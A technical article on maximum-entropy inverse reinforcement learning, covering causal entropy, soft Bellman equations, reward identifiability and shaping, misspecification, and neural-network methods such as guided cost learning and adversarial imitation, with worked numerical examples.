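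In inverse reinforcement learning, this error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a learner is estimating the weight $\theta$ that people put on money, and half of them take the first gamble. Under the approximation, more than half would take it at every weight except zero. The learner would therefore infer a weight of zero, meaning that these people do not care about money, when they may just be indifferent to risk.

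### Entropy over choices only

The correction changes which uncertainty counts. Someone who takes the gamble half the time generates 1.5 bits of entropy over paths, with 1 bit from the choice and half a bit from a coin toss that happens half the time. With no rewards, path entropy is highest when the person gambles two times in three, because all three paths are then equally likely, but nothing in the data supports a preference for gambling. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the coin's contribution "bonus entropy" and notes that it draws a learned policy towards places where the environment is unpredictable.

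This error differs from the one in the 2008 formula, although Rawat and Rust trace the risk-seeking to the entropy of the transitions. With all rewards at zero, the 2008 formula correctly gives the gamble 50%. It gives the wrong probability only when there are nonzero rewards to exponentiate.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey avoided both errors by maximizing causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far:

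$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $S_{1:t}$ means the states up to time $t$, and $A_{1:t-1}$ the earlier actions. For the person who gambles half the time, the causal entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the choice. Ordinary conditional entropy, which also conditions on later states, would be zero here because a payoff of 0 or 2 reveals that the person gambled. Causal entropy came from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to large populations of agents, still uses "causal" in this sense.

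The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated features, with the transition probabilities held at their true values. The game-theoretic justification still applies, since this policy minimizes the worst-case average loss for a forecaster who predicts each action from what has happened so far. Ziebart and colleagues point out that maximizing the other entropies and then averaging over future states does not guarantee this.

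### The soft Bellman equations

Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers again produces a reward $r(s,a)$ that is a weighted sum of features. The policy follows from two quantities, the soft value $V$ of a state and the soft value $Q$ of an action in that state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}.$$

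Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. As in 2008, a program works backward from the last step. If there is no last step, it repeats the updates until the values converge, which they always do when $\gamma$ is below 1.

The correction lies in the first equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the uncorrected version, without discounting, as

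$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')/\tau}\big].$$

At a temperature of 1, this makes the gamble worth $\log 4.19 = 1.43$. The corrected equation averages the values themselves, which makes the gamble worth 1, the same as the sure reward, so each option has a 50% probability.

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second equation with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equations, which describe an agent who always takes the best action. Lowering the temperature toward zero has the same effect. Between two actions worth 1 and 2, the corrected policy picks the better one 52% of the time at a temperature of 10, 73% at 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. In the uncorrected version, lowering the temperature makes the agent more reckless. At 0.1, it values the gamble at 1.93, almost as much as a certain win.

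Dividing all rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so the two cannot be inferred separately from demonstrations. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning therefore sets the temperature to 1.

These equations also solve a problem in which the reward is known from the start. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward plus a bonus for randomness:

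$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The soft value of a state is the largest total available from it. At a temperature of 1, the choice between the sure reward and the gamble has a soft value of 1.69, which is an expected reward of 1 plus 0.69 for the entropy of an even split. An inverse reinforcement learning program solves this forward problem again each time it adjusts the weights.

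*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives the same equations by treating the choice of actions as statistical inference. Exact inference gives the luck-seeking version, because conditioning on success also makes lucky transitions more likely. The remedy is to search only among distributions that keep the true transition probabilities.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still uses the 2008 formula for the likelihood of a path, although it defines its demonstrator by the maximum-entropy objective above. The two agree only if the outcomes of actions are certain.

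### Tests of the correction

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used a simulated game of pursuit and evasion to compare the corrected model with one that averages over future states. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each gained or lost reward for sharing a cell with each of the others. An attempted move succeeded with a fixed probability between 20% and 100%. In each of six settings, the researchers trained both models on five 40-step runs and used them to predict the actions in a sixth run. The corrected model's predictions were consistently better than the other model's.

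The corrected model had an advantage in the game because the simulated agents had planned with the true odds. If a person overestimated the chance of winning, the model would infer that they valued the prize more than they did. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) addresses this with a method that first infers what people believe their actions lead to, from their behaviour on tasks with known rewards. It then uses those beliefs to infer their goals in new tasks.

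A second experiment used a helicopter simulator with random disturbances. The demonstrations were five attempts to hover, with noise added to the controls to make the flights imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues learned one cost function with maximum margin planning and another with causal entropy, then computed the best controller for each. The maximum-margin controller did badly under the true cost, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The theory guarantees that it will do at least as well when costs are quadratic.

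Causal entropy also applies when the agent sees only part of the situation. In a third test, a simulated mechanic looked for the fault in a car that would not start, and could learn a component's state only by testing it. The model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a count of past actions did, even with a tenth of the training data. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, then applied the approach to recorded human behaviour, including weeks of pedestrian movement indoors.

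### A better derivation of the 2008 model

Snoswell and colleagues returned to the 2008 distribution in 2020 and derived it without the assumption of a constant partition function. Let $q(\zeta)$ be the product of the transition probabilities along a path, including the probability of its starting state. They looked for the distribution closest to $q$ that matches the demonstrated features:

$$\min_P\; D(P\,\|\,q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1 .$$

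Lagrange multipliers give $P(\zeta) \propto q(\zeta)\, e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$, the same formula that Ziebart and colleagues had reached by approximation. It is now the exact solution to a clearly stated problem, but it still gives the gamble a probability of 61%.

The two models differ in which distributions they allow. In the problem above, $P$ can be any distribution over paths, so it can change the odds of a coin flip if that helps to match the features. If we require $P$ to keep the true odds, the transition probabilities in $P$ and $q$ cancel, and the KL divergence becomes minus the causal entropy. Minimizing it then gives the corrected model. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues had already tried measuring entropy relative to the environment's dynamics, and they described their first treatment of randomness as approximate.

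Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms, and most implementations online, only approximate the expected state visits that the gradient needs. In the gamble, for example, the published procedure computes the 61% with the luck-seeking formula but then uses the coin's true odds to work out what follows, which gives an expected reward of 1. Under the model's own distribution over paths, the expected reward is 1.46. They proved the mismatch for an environment in which every action leads to a random state, where the published procedure gives the same number of visits to every state whatever the reward.

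To measure the effect, they used FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which a walker crosses a slippery four-by-four grid. They learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, found the best policy for it, and compared that policy's value with the value of the truly best policy, adding up the differences over all states. Over 50 repetitions, their exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2. The 2008 procedure had an error of 634.0, and a version that its inventors revised in 2010 had 596.7. (The revision is separate from the causal-entropy method, which was not part of the comparison.)

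Even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts, because of the ice. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations, the remaining error of 55.2 fell to zero. One would expect this from a model that assumes people can count on luck, since it would treat an unlucky slip as partly a choice.

The published procedure also did badly on the Porto taxi data, where the result of every turn was certain, so chance does not explain all of its failures. One possible reason for the poor results is that the procedure uses the same action probabilities at every step, while the exact probabilities depend on how many steps remain.

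### When outcomes are certain

If each action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average over. The logarithm and the exponential in the uncorrected equation cancel, and both versions give $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models then assign the same probability to every path. With a fixed starting state, no discounting and a temperature of 1, the probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities:

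$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t) = \exp\Big(\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]\Big) = \frac{e^{\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}}{e^{V(s_0)}} .$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the value of the starting state remains (the value after the last step is zero). The denominator is the partition function from 2008. Text generation is also deterministic in this sense, since each step only appends the chosen token. A single distribution over complete responses, with probabilities proportional to their exponentiated rewards, can therefore describe a language model's token-by-token choices exactly.

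## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

Inferring a reward from demonstrations involves two ambiguities. First, many distributions over behaviour match the demonstrated features, and maximum entropy picks one of them. Second, many different rewards produce that one distribution, and maximizing entropy does not choose among them. This second ambiguity was less visible in the earlier examples because the reward could depend only on a few features, such as miles of local road. It is large when a learner may assign any reward to each action in each state.

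### Potential shaping

Suppose a driver can take a direct road to work, with a reward of 2, or go in two stages through a village, with a reward of 1 for the first stage and 0 for the second. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal driver takes the direct road 73% of the time.

We now assign each place a number called its potential, which is 5 for the village and 0 for home and work. To the reward for each stretch of road, we add the potential of the place where it ends and subtract the potential of the place where it starts. The first stage now has a reward of 1 + 5 = 6 and the second 0 − 5 = −5, while the reward for the direct road is still 2. The route through the village still totals 1, so the driver still takes the direct road 73% of the time.

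Researchers call this potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Every possible future from a state $s$ loses the same $\Phi(s)$, and the later potentials cancel in pairs, so no action gains on another. The same goes for soft-optimal policies. The soft values $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$, and the policy depends only on the difference between them.

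Ng, Harada and Russell were studying ordinary reinforcement learning, where engineers often add bonuses to guide a learner towards a goal. A bonus of 5 for each arrival in the village, with no deduction for leaving, could make it worthwhile to drive in and out all day. They traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only changes that come from a potential and multiplication by a positive number are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. This guarantee is useful to engineers, but it also means that someone who sees only the driver's choices cannot tell rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 6 and −5.

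### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this goes when the learner knows the soft-optimal policy $\pi$ perfectly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the temperature $\tau$. Choose any function $v$ of the state. Then exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value function:

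$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

The formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equations. The harder part of the proof shows that $v$ is the soft value under this reward, and relies on $\gamma$ being below 1. Cao and colleagues give a similar formula for tasks of limited length.

The network of three routes from the 2008 method shows what this freedom looks like. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere turns the reward into the logarithm of the policy:

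| Choice | Probability | Original reward | Reward with $v = 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway, from home | 4/7 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Exit, from home | 3/7 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Shorter road, from the junction | 2/3 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| Longer road, from the junction | 1/3 | −1.39 | −1.10 |

Each complete route scores 0.56 less in the last column than in the one before it, so the predicted shares are the same. But the two columns tell different stories about the driver. In the original, only local road matters. In the other, the driver dislikes the exit itself and never needs to think about what comes after it. (For a language model, this reward would be the log-probability of each token.)

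With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so one number per state is left undetermined. On the Pittsburgh road network, that would have been more than 300,000 numbers if Ziebart and colleagues had not restricted the reward to 22 features.

A second agent with the same reward can remove the ambiguity. Suppose another driver values a reward half as much if it comes one stage later. Under the original reward, the route through the village is worth 1 to this driver, who takes it 27% of the time. Under the shaped reward, it is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the driver takes it 82% of the time. We can therefore tell which reward is right by watching this impatient driver, although we couldn't by watching the patient one.

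Cao and colleagues prove this in general for two agents who differ in their discount factors or in their transition probabilities. The two observed policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that any other change to the reward would alter at least one agent's behaviour. They warn that if the two agents' situations are almost alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. A single agent with a deadline can sometimes be enough. When the reward function is the same at every step and the learner knows what the final state is worth, the way the agent's behaviour changes as time runs out may identify the reward.

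### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

It often doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards a learner finds. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify data sources by which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged, and uses of the reward by which changes leave the result unchanged. A source is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

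Letting the reward depend on the outcome of an action adds an ambiguity when outcomes are uncertain. An action that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average reward as one that gives 1 either way, so a soft-optimal agent treats them alike. Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution for changes that move reward between an action's outcomes while keeping the average the same.

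| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards in unreachable places |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible transitions |
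| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least rescaling, and in some environments much more |

The comparisons in the table come from someone who looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Mistakes make these comparisons more informative if the person makes more of them when the trajectories are close in reward, because the error rate then indicates the size of the difference. With a perfect judge, we could learn only which trajectory is better.

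Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because an agent that weighs risks needs to know the sizes of rewards. A soft-optimal policy is not enough to determine a state's value or to rank trajectories that start in different states, because shaping changes both.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that an expert's behaviour also places no constraint on the reward in places the expert never goes. Skalse and colleagues had shown this for finite sets of states, and the paper extends it to continuous states and actions. Because a soft-optimal expert gives every available action some probability, these are only the places that nobody could reach from the starting point. Behaviour does provide evidence about places the expert merely avoids,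 but that evidence may take a very long time to appear. If a road has a reward of −10 and the alternative 0, a soft-optimal driver takes the road about once in 22,000 trips. A learner with 1,000 recorded trips could hardly tell this from a reward of −20. The paper also shows that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but its measure of error gives little weight to combinations of features that the behaviour barely reveals.

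### When the roads change

The main argument for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy was that a reward still applies after the environment changes. Cao and colleagues compare this argument with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which said that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to past decisions can mispredict the effect of the change. An inferred reward avoids this problem only if it is correct.

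Suppose the learner has inferred the shaped rewards of 6 and −5 for the driver who can go through the village. The city then builds a bypass, so that the first road out of home leads straight to work. The true reward for that road is still 1, against 2 for the direct road, so the driver still takes it 27% of the time. The learner predicts 98% because it assigns the road a reward of 6. Of those 6 points, 5 were for arriving in the village, and the −5 for leaving it used to cancel them. The driver now skips the village, so the −5 no longer applies.

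This may seem to contradict Ng and colleagues, whose shaping is harmless whatever the transitions. Their formula, however, recomputes the potential from the place where the driver actually ends up, which would give the new road 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. A reward stored for each state and action has the old destination built into it, as Cao and colleagues point out. The learner cannot repair this afterwards, because the first road always led to the village and nothing in the data shows how to divide the 6 points between the road and the village. (Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, tries to remove the shaping by letting the reward depend only on the state.)

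Moving reward between outcomes causes a similar problem. With a fair coin, rewards of 2 for winning and 0 for losing, of 1 for both, or of 0 for winning and 2 for losing all average 1, so they explain the same behaviour. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 1.8, 1 or 0.2, depending on which rewards the learner chose. Skalse and colleagues prove that the error has no limit. Wherever the new probabilities differ from the old, for any average value there is a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value under the new probabilities. For example, rewards of −504 for a win and 506 for a loss average 1 with a fair coin, but make the gamble worth −100 if the chance of winning is 60%. The proof needs a reward that depends on the outcome, so a learner can avoid this particular problem by attaching rewards only to states and actions, if the true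 reward has that form.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when the learner is slightly wrong about this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

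A wrong temperature does no harm, since it only rescales the reward. But with any error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, so the two may be almost unrelated. With small errors in the observed policy, the distance cannot even be guaranteed to be below 1.

Shaping also explains why a wrong discount factor can mislead the learner. Suppose the driver does not discount, but the learner assumes a factor of 0.99. A potential of −500 at the village turns the rewards of 1 and 0 into −494 and 500. At the assumed discount they are worth −494 + 495 = 1, so they fit the driver's behaviour perfectly. Without discounting they are worth 6, and the learner infers that the driver would do best to go through the village. A smaller error in the discount has the same effect if the potential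 is larger.

The result for errors in the policy has a simpler explanation. If one driver takes a road 50.1% of the time and another takes it 49.9% of the time, they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences.

These are worst cases, and I don't think they show that a small mistake usually ruins the inference. A learner that penalizes large weights would be unlikely to choose −494 and 500. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, although the set must still contain the true one. Confusing 50.1% with 49.9% matters little if the driver is nearly indifferent, but it matters more if the split is close to even because the driver is careless about something important. Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the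 agent did lead to large errors in the reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

### Goals and mistakes

A person buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses this example to show how preferences can change over time. The membership has a reward of −1, exercise −16 and its benefits 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two. Before buying, the whole plan looks worthwhile because its value is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has the membership, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

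An observer could also suppose that this person plans perfectly and simply likes owning a membership card. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but someone who wanted to help would act very differently depending on which was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever we do on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the observations makes our loss at least half the largest possible loss.

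The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
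- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

The proof is short. If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour is at most slightly longer than a program for the simplest explanation. Each absurd explanation needs only the behaviour and a few more instructions, so it too is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Similarly, every explanation has a mirror image with the opposite reward and a planner that minimizes instead of maximizing. For the gym member who wants to be fit but plans badly, the mirror image is someone who wants to be unfit and fails at that just as systematically.

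Watching the person in more environments helped with shaping, but it does not help here because the absurd explanations can reproduce the additional behaviour too. Asking people what they want does not settle it either, because speech is also behaviour, and treating it as honest assumes something about the planner.

The proof shows that the absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. To show that simplicity favours them over the sensible explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible one to take much longer to describe, which they only conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

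The conjecture is plausible for humans, but it would probably fail for a chess program. The shortest description of the program's moves is probably a search procedure plus the goal of winning, so the sensible explanation is about as short as the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations must contain that behaviour, so they can't be shorter than it. Explanations of nearly equal length can also differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. The choice of programming language determines which explanation this favours, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible one would be the shortest in some languages.

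The mirror-image explanation, that people act to minimize the opposite reward, is harder to dismiss. It does not depend on the conjecture, and an instruction to minimize is about as long as an instruction to maximize. Simplicity alone therefore gives little reason to think that people want what they seem to want rather than its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which they call normative because observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but found serious practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. A third approach treats people as doing the best they can with limited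 computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do, and object that it would equate human goals with those of evolution.

In the 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that people's behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the optimal policy if they discount hyperbolically, or in any other way that is not exponential. This is true even when the learner models the discounting correctly.

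Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are soft-optimal and discount future rewards exponentially or not at all. This does no harm when the aim is to predict or imitate behaviour in the same environment, but the inferred reward can be wrong. For example, if someone regularly buys gym memberships and never uses them, the method will infer that they enjoy buying memberships, even if they bought each one intending to exercise.

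## Neural-network rewards on roads and robots, 2015 to 2024

The methods of 2008 and 2010 needed hand-chosen features and a map small enough for a program to process every state. For a robot arm pouring from a cup, useful features are hard to choose by hand, and there are too many states to process. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also needed new ways to handle the partition function $Z$, the sum over all trajectories.

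### Visit counts as an error signal

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) devised a test called Binaryworld, in which every cell of a grid is red or blue and a cell's reward depends on the three-by-three block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can produce this reward. An engineer could add a separate feature for each of the 512 possible blocks, but then the demonstrations would have to cover nearly all of them. Wulfmeier and his colleagues instead trained a neural network to compute the reward from the nine colours.

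Feature matching makes little sense without fixed features, but we can still choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Gleave and Toyer point out that this form of the problem also works for nonlinear rewards. Let $\mu_D(s)$ be the average number of visits to state $s$ in the demonstrations and $\mu_\theta(s)$ the expected number under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

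$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

The bracket is the difference between the drivers' visits and the model's, and the last factor is the effect of each parameter on the reward, computed by backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network). The seven drivers from the 2008 example show how this extends the old rule. If all rewards start at zero, the model gives each route a third of the drivers, while the true shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The differences are 5/21, −1/21 and −4/21. With a linear reward, we multiply these by the routes' 0, 1 and 2 miles of local road and add the results, which gives −3/7, the same gradient as before. With a neural network, backpropagation passes the three differences back through the layers to compute the gradient for each parameter.

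At each training step, the network computes a reward for every state. The program then solves the soft Bellman equations for these rewards, works out the expected visits and adjusts the network. It handles $Z$ much as Ziebart and colleagues did, by planning over the whole map, and has to plan again after every adjustment. The problem is also no longer convex, so training can end at a local optimum.

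In Binaryworld, the network recovered the reward map accurately. A competing method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs have similar rewards, made errors on blocks that the demonstrations had not covered. On an older benchmark, a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects, the Gaussian-process method did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. In both tests, 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random. Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained a network on the raw colours of the map, without specifying which neighbours mattered, and it approached the same performance given more demonstrations. These experiments showed that a network could replace hand-made features, but they used small synthetic grids and did not show that the method would work on larger maps.

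### Estimating the partition function with a policy

A robot arm moves continuously, so there are infinitely many trajectories, and nobody can write down exactly what will happen when a plate touches a dish rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated $Z$ from trajectories that the robot actually tried. (They learned a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.) If a policy produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, then

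$$Z = \sum_\tau e^{r(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)} .$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the policy tries some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate is correct on average for any policy that could produce every trajectory, but some policies make it far noisier than others. In the example with three routes, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so $Z$ is 1.75. A policy that picks routes evenly gives a value of 3, 1.5 or 0.75 for each sample. One that takes the first route 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time gives 1.02, 50 or 25. With ten samples, it has an 82% chance of taking only the first route, which would make the estimate 1.02. A policy with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives 1.75 every time. The best policy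 for estimating $Z$ is therefore the one the model predicts, which we can't know before we have the reward.

Finn and colleagues improved the policy and the reward together, so they did not have to solve a complete planning problem between adjustments of the reward. The robot tries the current policy a few times, and the program adds the new trajectories to all those collected so far and adjusts the reward. The program then takes one step of reinforcement learning, which moves the policy towards high reward and high entropy. A limit on the KL divergence between successive policies keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

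The program weights each sample by its term in the estimate of $Z$ and uses the weighted average in place of the model's expected visits. Some earlier methods had dropped the division by $q$, and Finn and colleagues showed that methods without it fail to recover good rewards. They also had to add demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, the program could raise the reward of the demonstrated trajectories indefinitely without raising its estimate of $Z$, because none of the samples would resemble them.

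A flexible reward can also overfit 25 or 30 demonstrations, so the researchers added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in the reward along a trajectory. The other favors a reward that rises steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks with a single goal.

The real-world tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided an arm by hand to demonstrate placing a plate gently in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate with its camera. The robot had cracked one of the plates when using a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers compared their method with relative entropy IRL, which estimates $Z$ from samples that do not adapt to the reward.

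| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy from the finished reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple reward without a network | 0% | 0% | n/a |

In the guided cost learning column, the program kept adjusting the reward while the robot practised with the target in its new position. In the last column, the researchers fixed the reward and trained a new policy from scratch. The success rate on pouring fell from 84.7% to 34%, so the reward had been good enough to train one policy but did not describe pouring in general. Finn and colleagues wrote that on difficult tasks one could keep the policy and discard the reward, even though the method's purpose is to find a reward.

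### A discriminator that contains the reward

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014 to generate images, also alternate between updating two models: a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a sample is real. The discriminator learns to distinguish real samples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. If real data have the distribution $p$ and generated samples have the distribution $q$, the best possible discriminator is $D = p/(p+q)$.

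Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a small change to the discriminator turns this game into guided cost learning. When the generator is a policy, we can compute $q(\tau)$, so the discriminator only has to learn $p$. They gave $p$ the maximum-entropy form:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)} = \sigma\big(r(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

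This is an ordinary classifier whose score is the reward minus $\log q$, with $\log Z$ as an adjustable constant. Its usual loss is $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log D] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$-\mathbb{E}_p\big[(1-D)\nabla r\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\,\nabla r\big] = -\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla r] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_p\big[D\,\nabla r\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\,\nabla r\big]\Big).$$

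The first term on the right is an average over the demonstrations. The bracket is an importance-sampling estimate of the same average under the model. Half the samples are demonstrations and half are trajectories from the policy, each weighted appropriately using $D$. The gradient therefore compares demonstrated and expected behaviour, as in 2008, with the sign reversed because this is a loss.

Setting the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to the constant $\log Z$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_p[D] + \mathbb{E}_q[D] = 1$, which holds exactly when $Z$ equals its importance-sampling estimate. Training the classifier thus estimates the partition function $Z$ without a separate calculation.

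Finn, Christiano and colleagues used $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the policy's reward, which equals $r - \log Z - \log q$. Its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant, so maximizing it is the usual maximum-entropy problem.

The three routes show what the change to the discriminator achieves. If the policy picks routes evenly, an ideal ordinary discriminator has log-odds, $\log p - \log q$, of 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. These fall by 0.69 per local mile, so in this case they reveal the reward. But once the policy has learned to split 4:2:1 as the drivers do, the log-odds are zero for every route and no longer show what drivers prefer. The modified discriminator keeps the reward in a separate term, which still falls by 0.69 per local mile.

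A policy whose probabilities we can compute could just learn by behaviour cloning, but Finn and colleagues argue that the adversarial route helps when the policy is too simple to reproduce all the demonstrations. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, but the robot's controller can only vary around a single path. Cloning maximizes the likelihood of both halves, so it puts the path in the middle and the robot hits the obstacle. A reward network can score both sides highly and the middle poorly, and a policy trained on that reward will choose one side. The robot then avoids the obstacle, though its behaviour is less varied than the demonstrations.

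### Imitation without a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why someone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward first. They derived their method, GAIL, by analyzing what inverse reinforcement learning achieves when it is followed by reinforcement learning.

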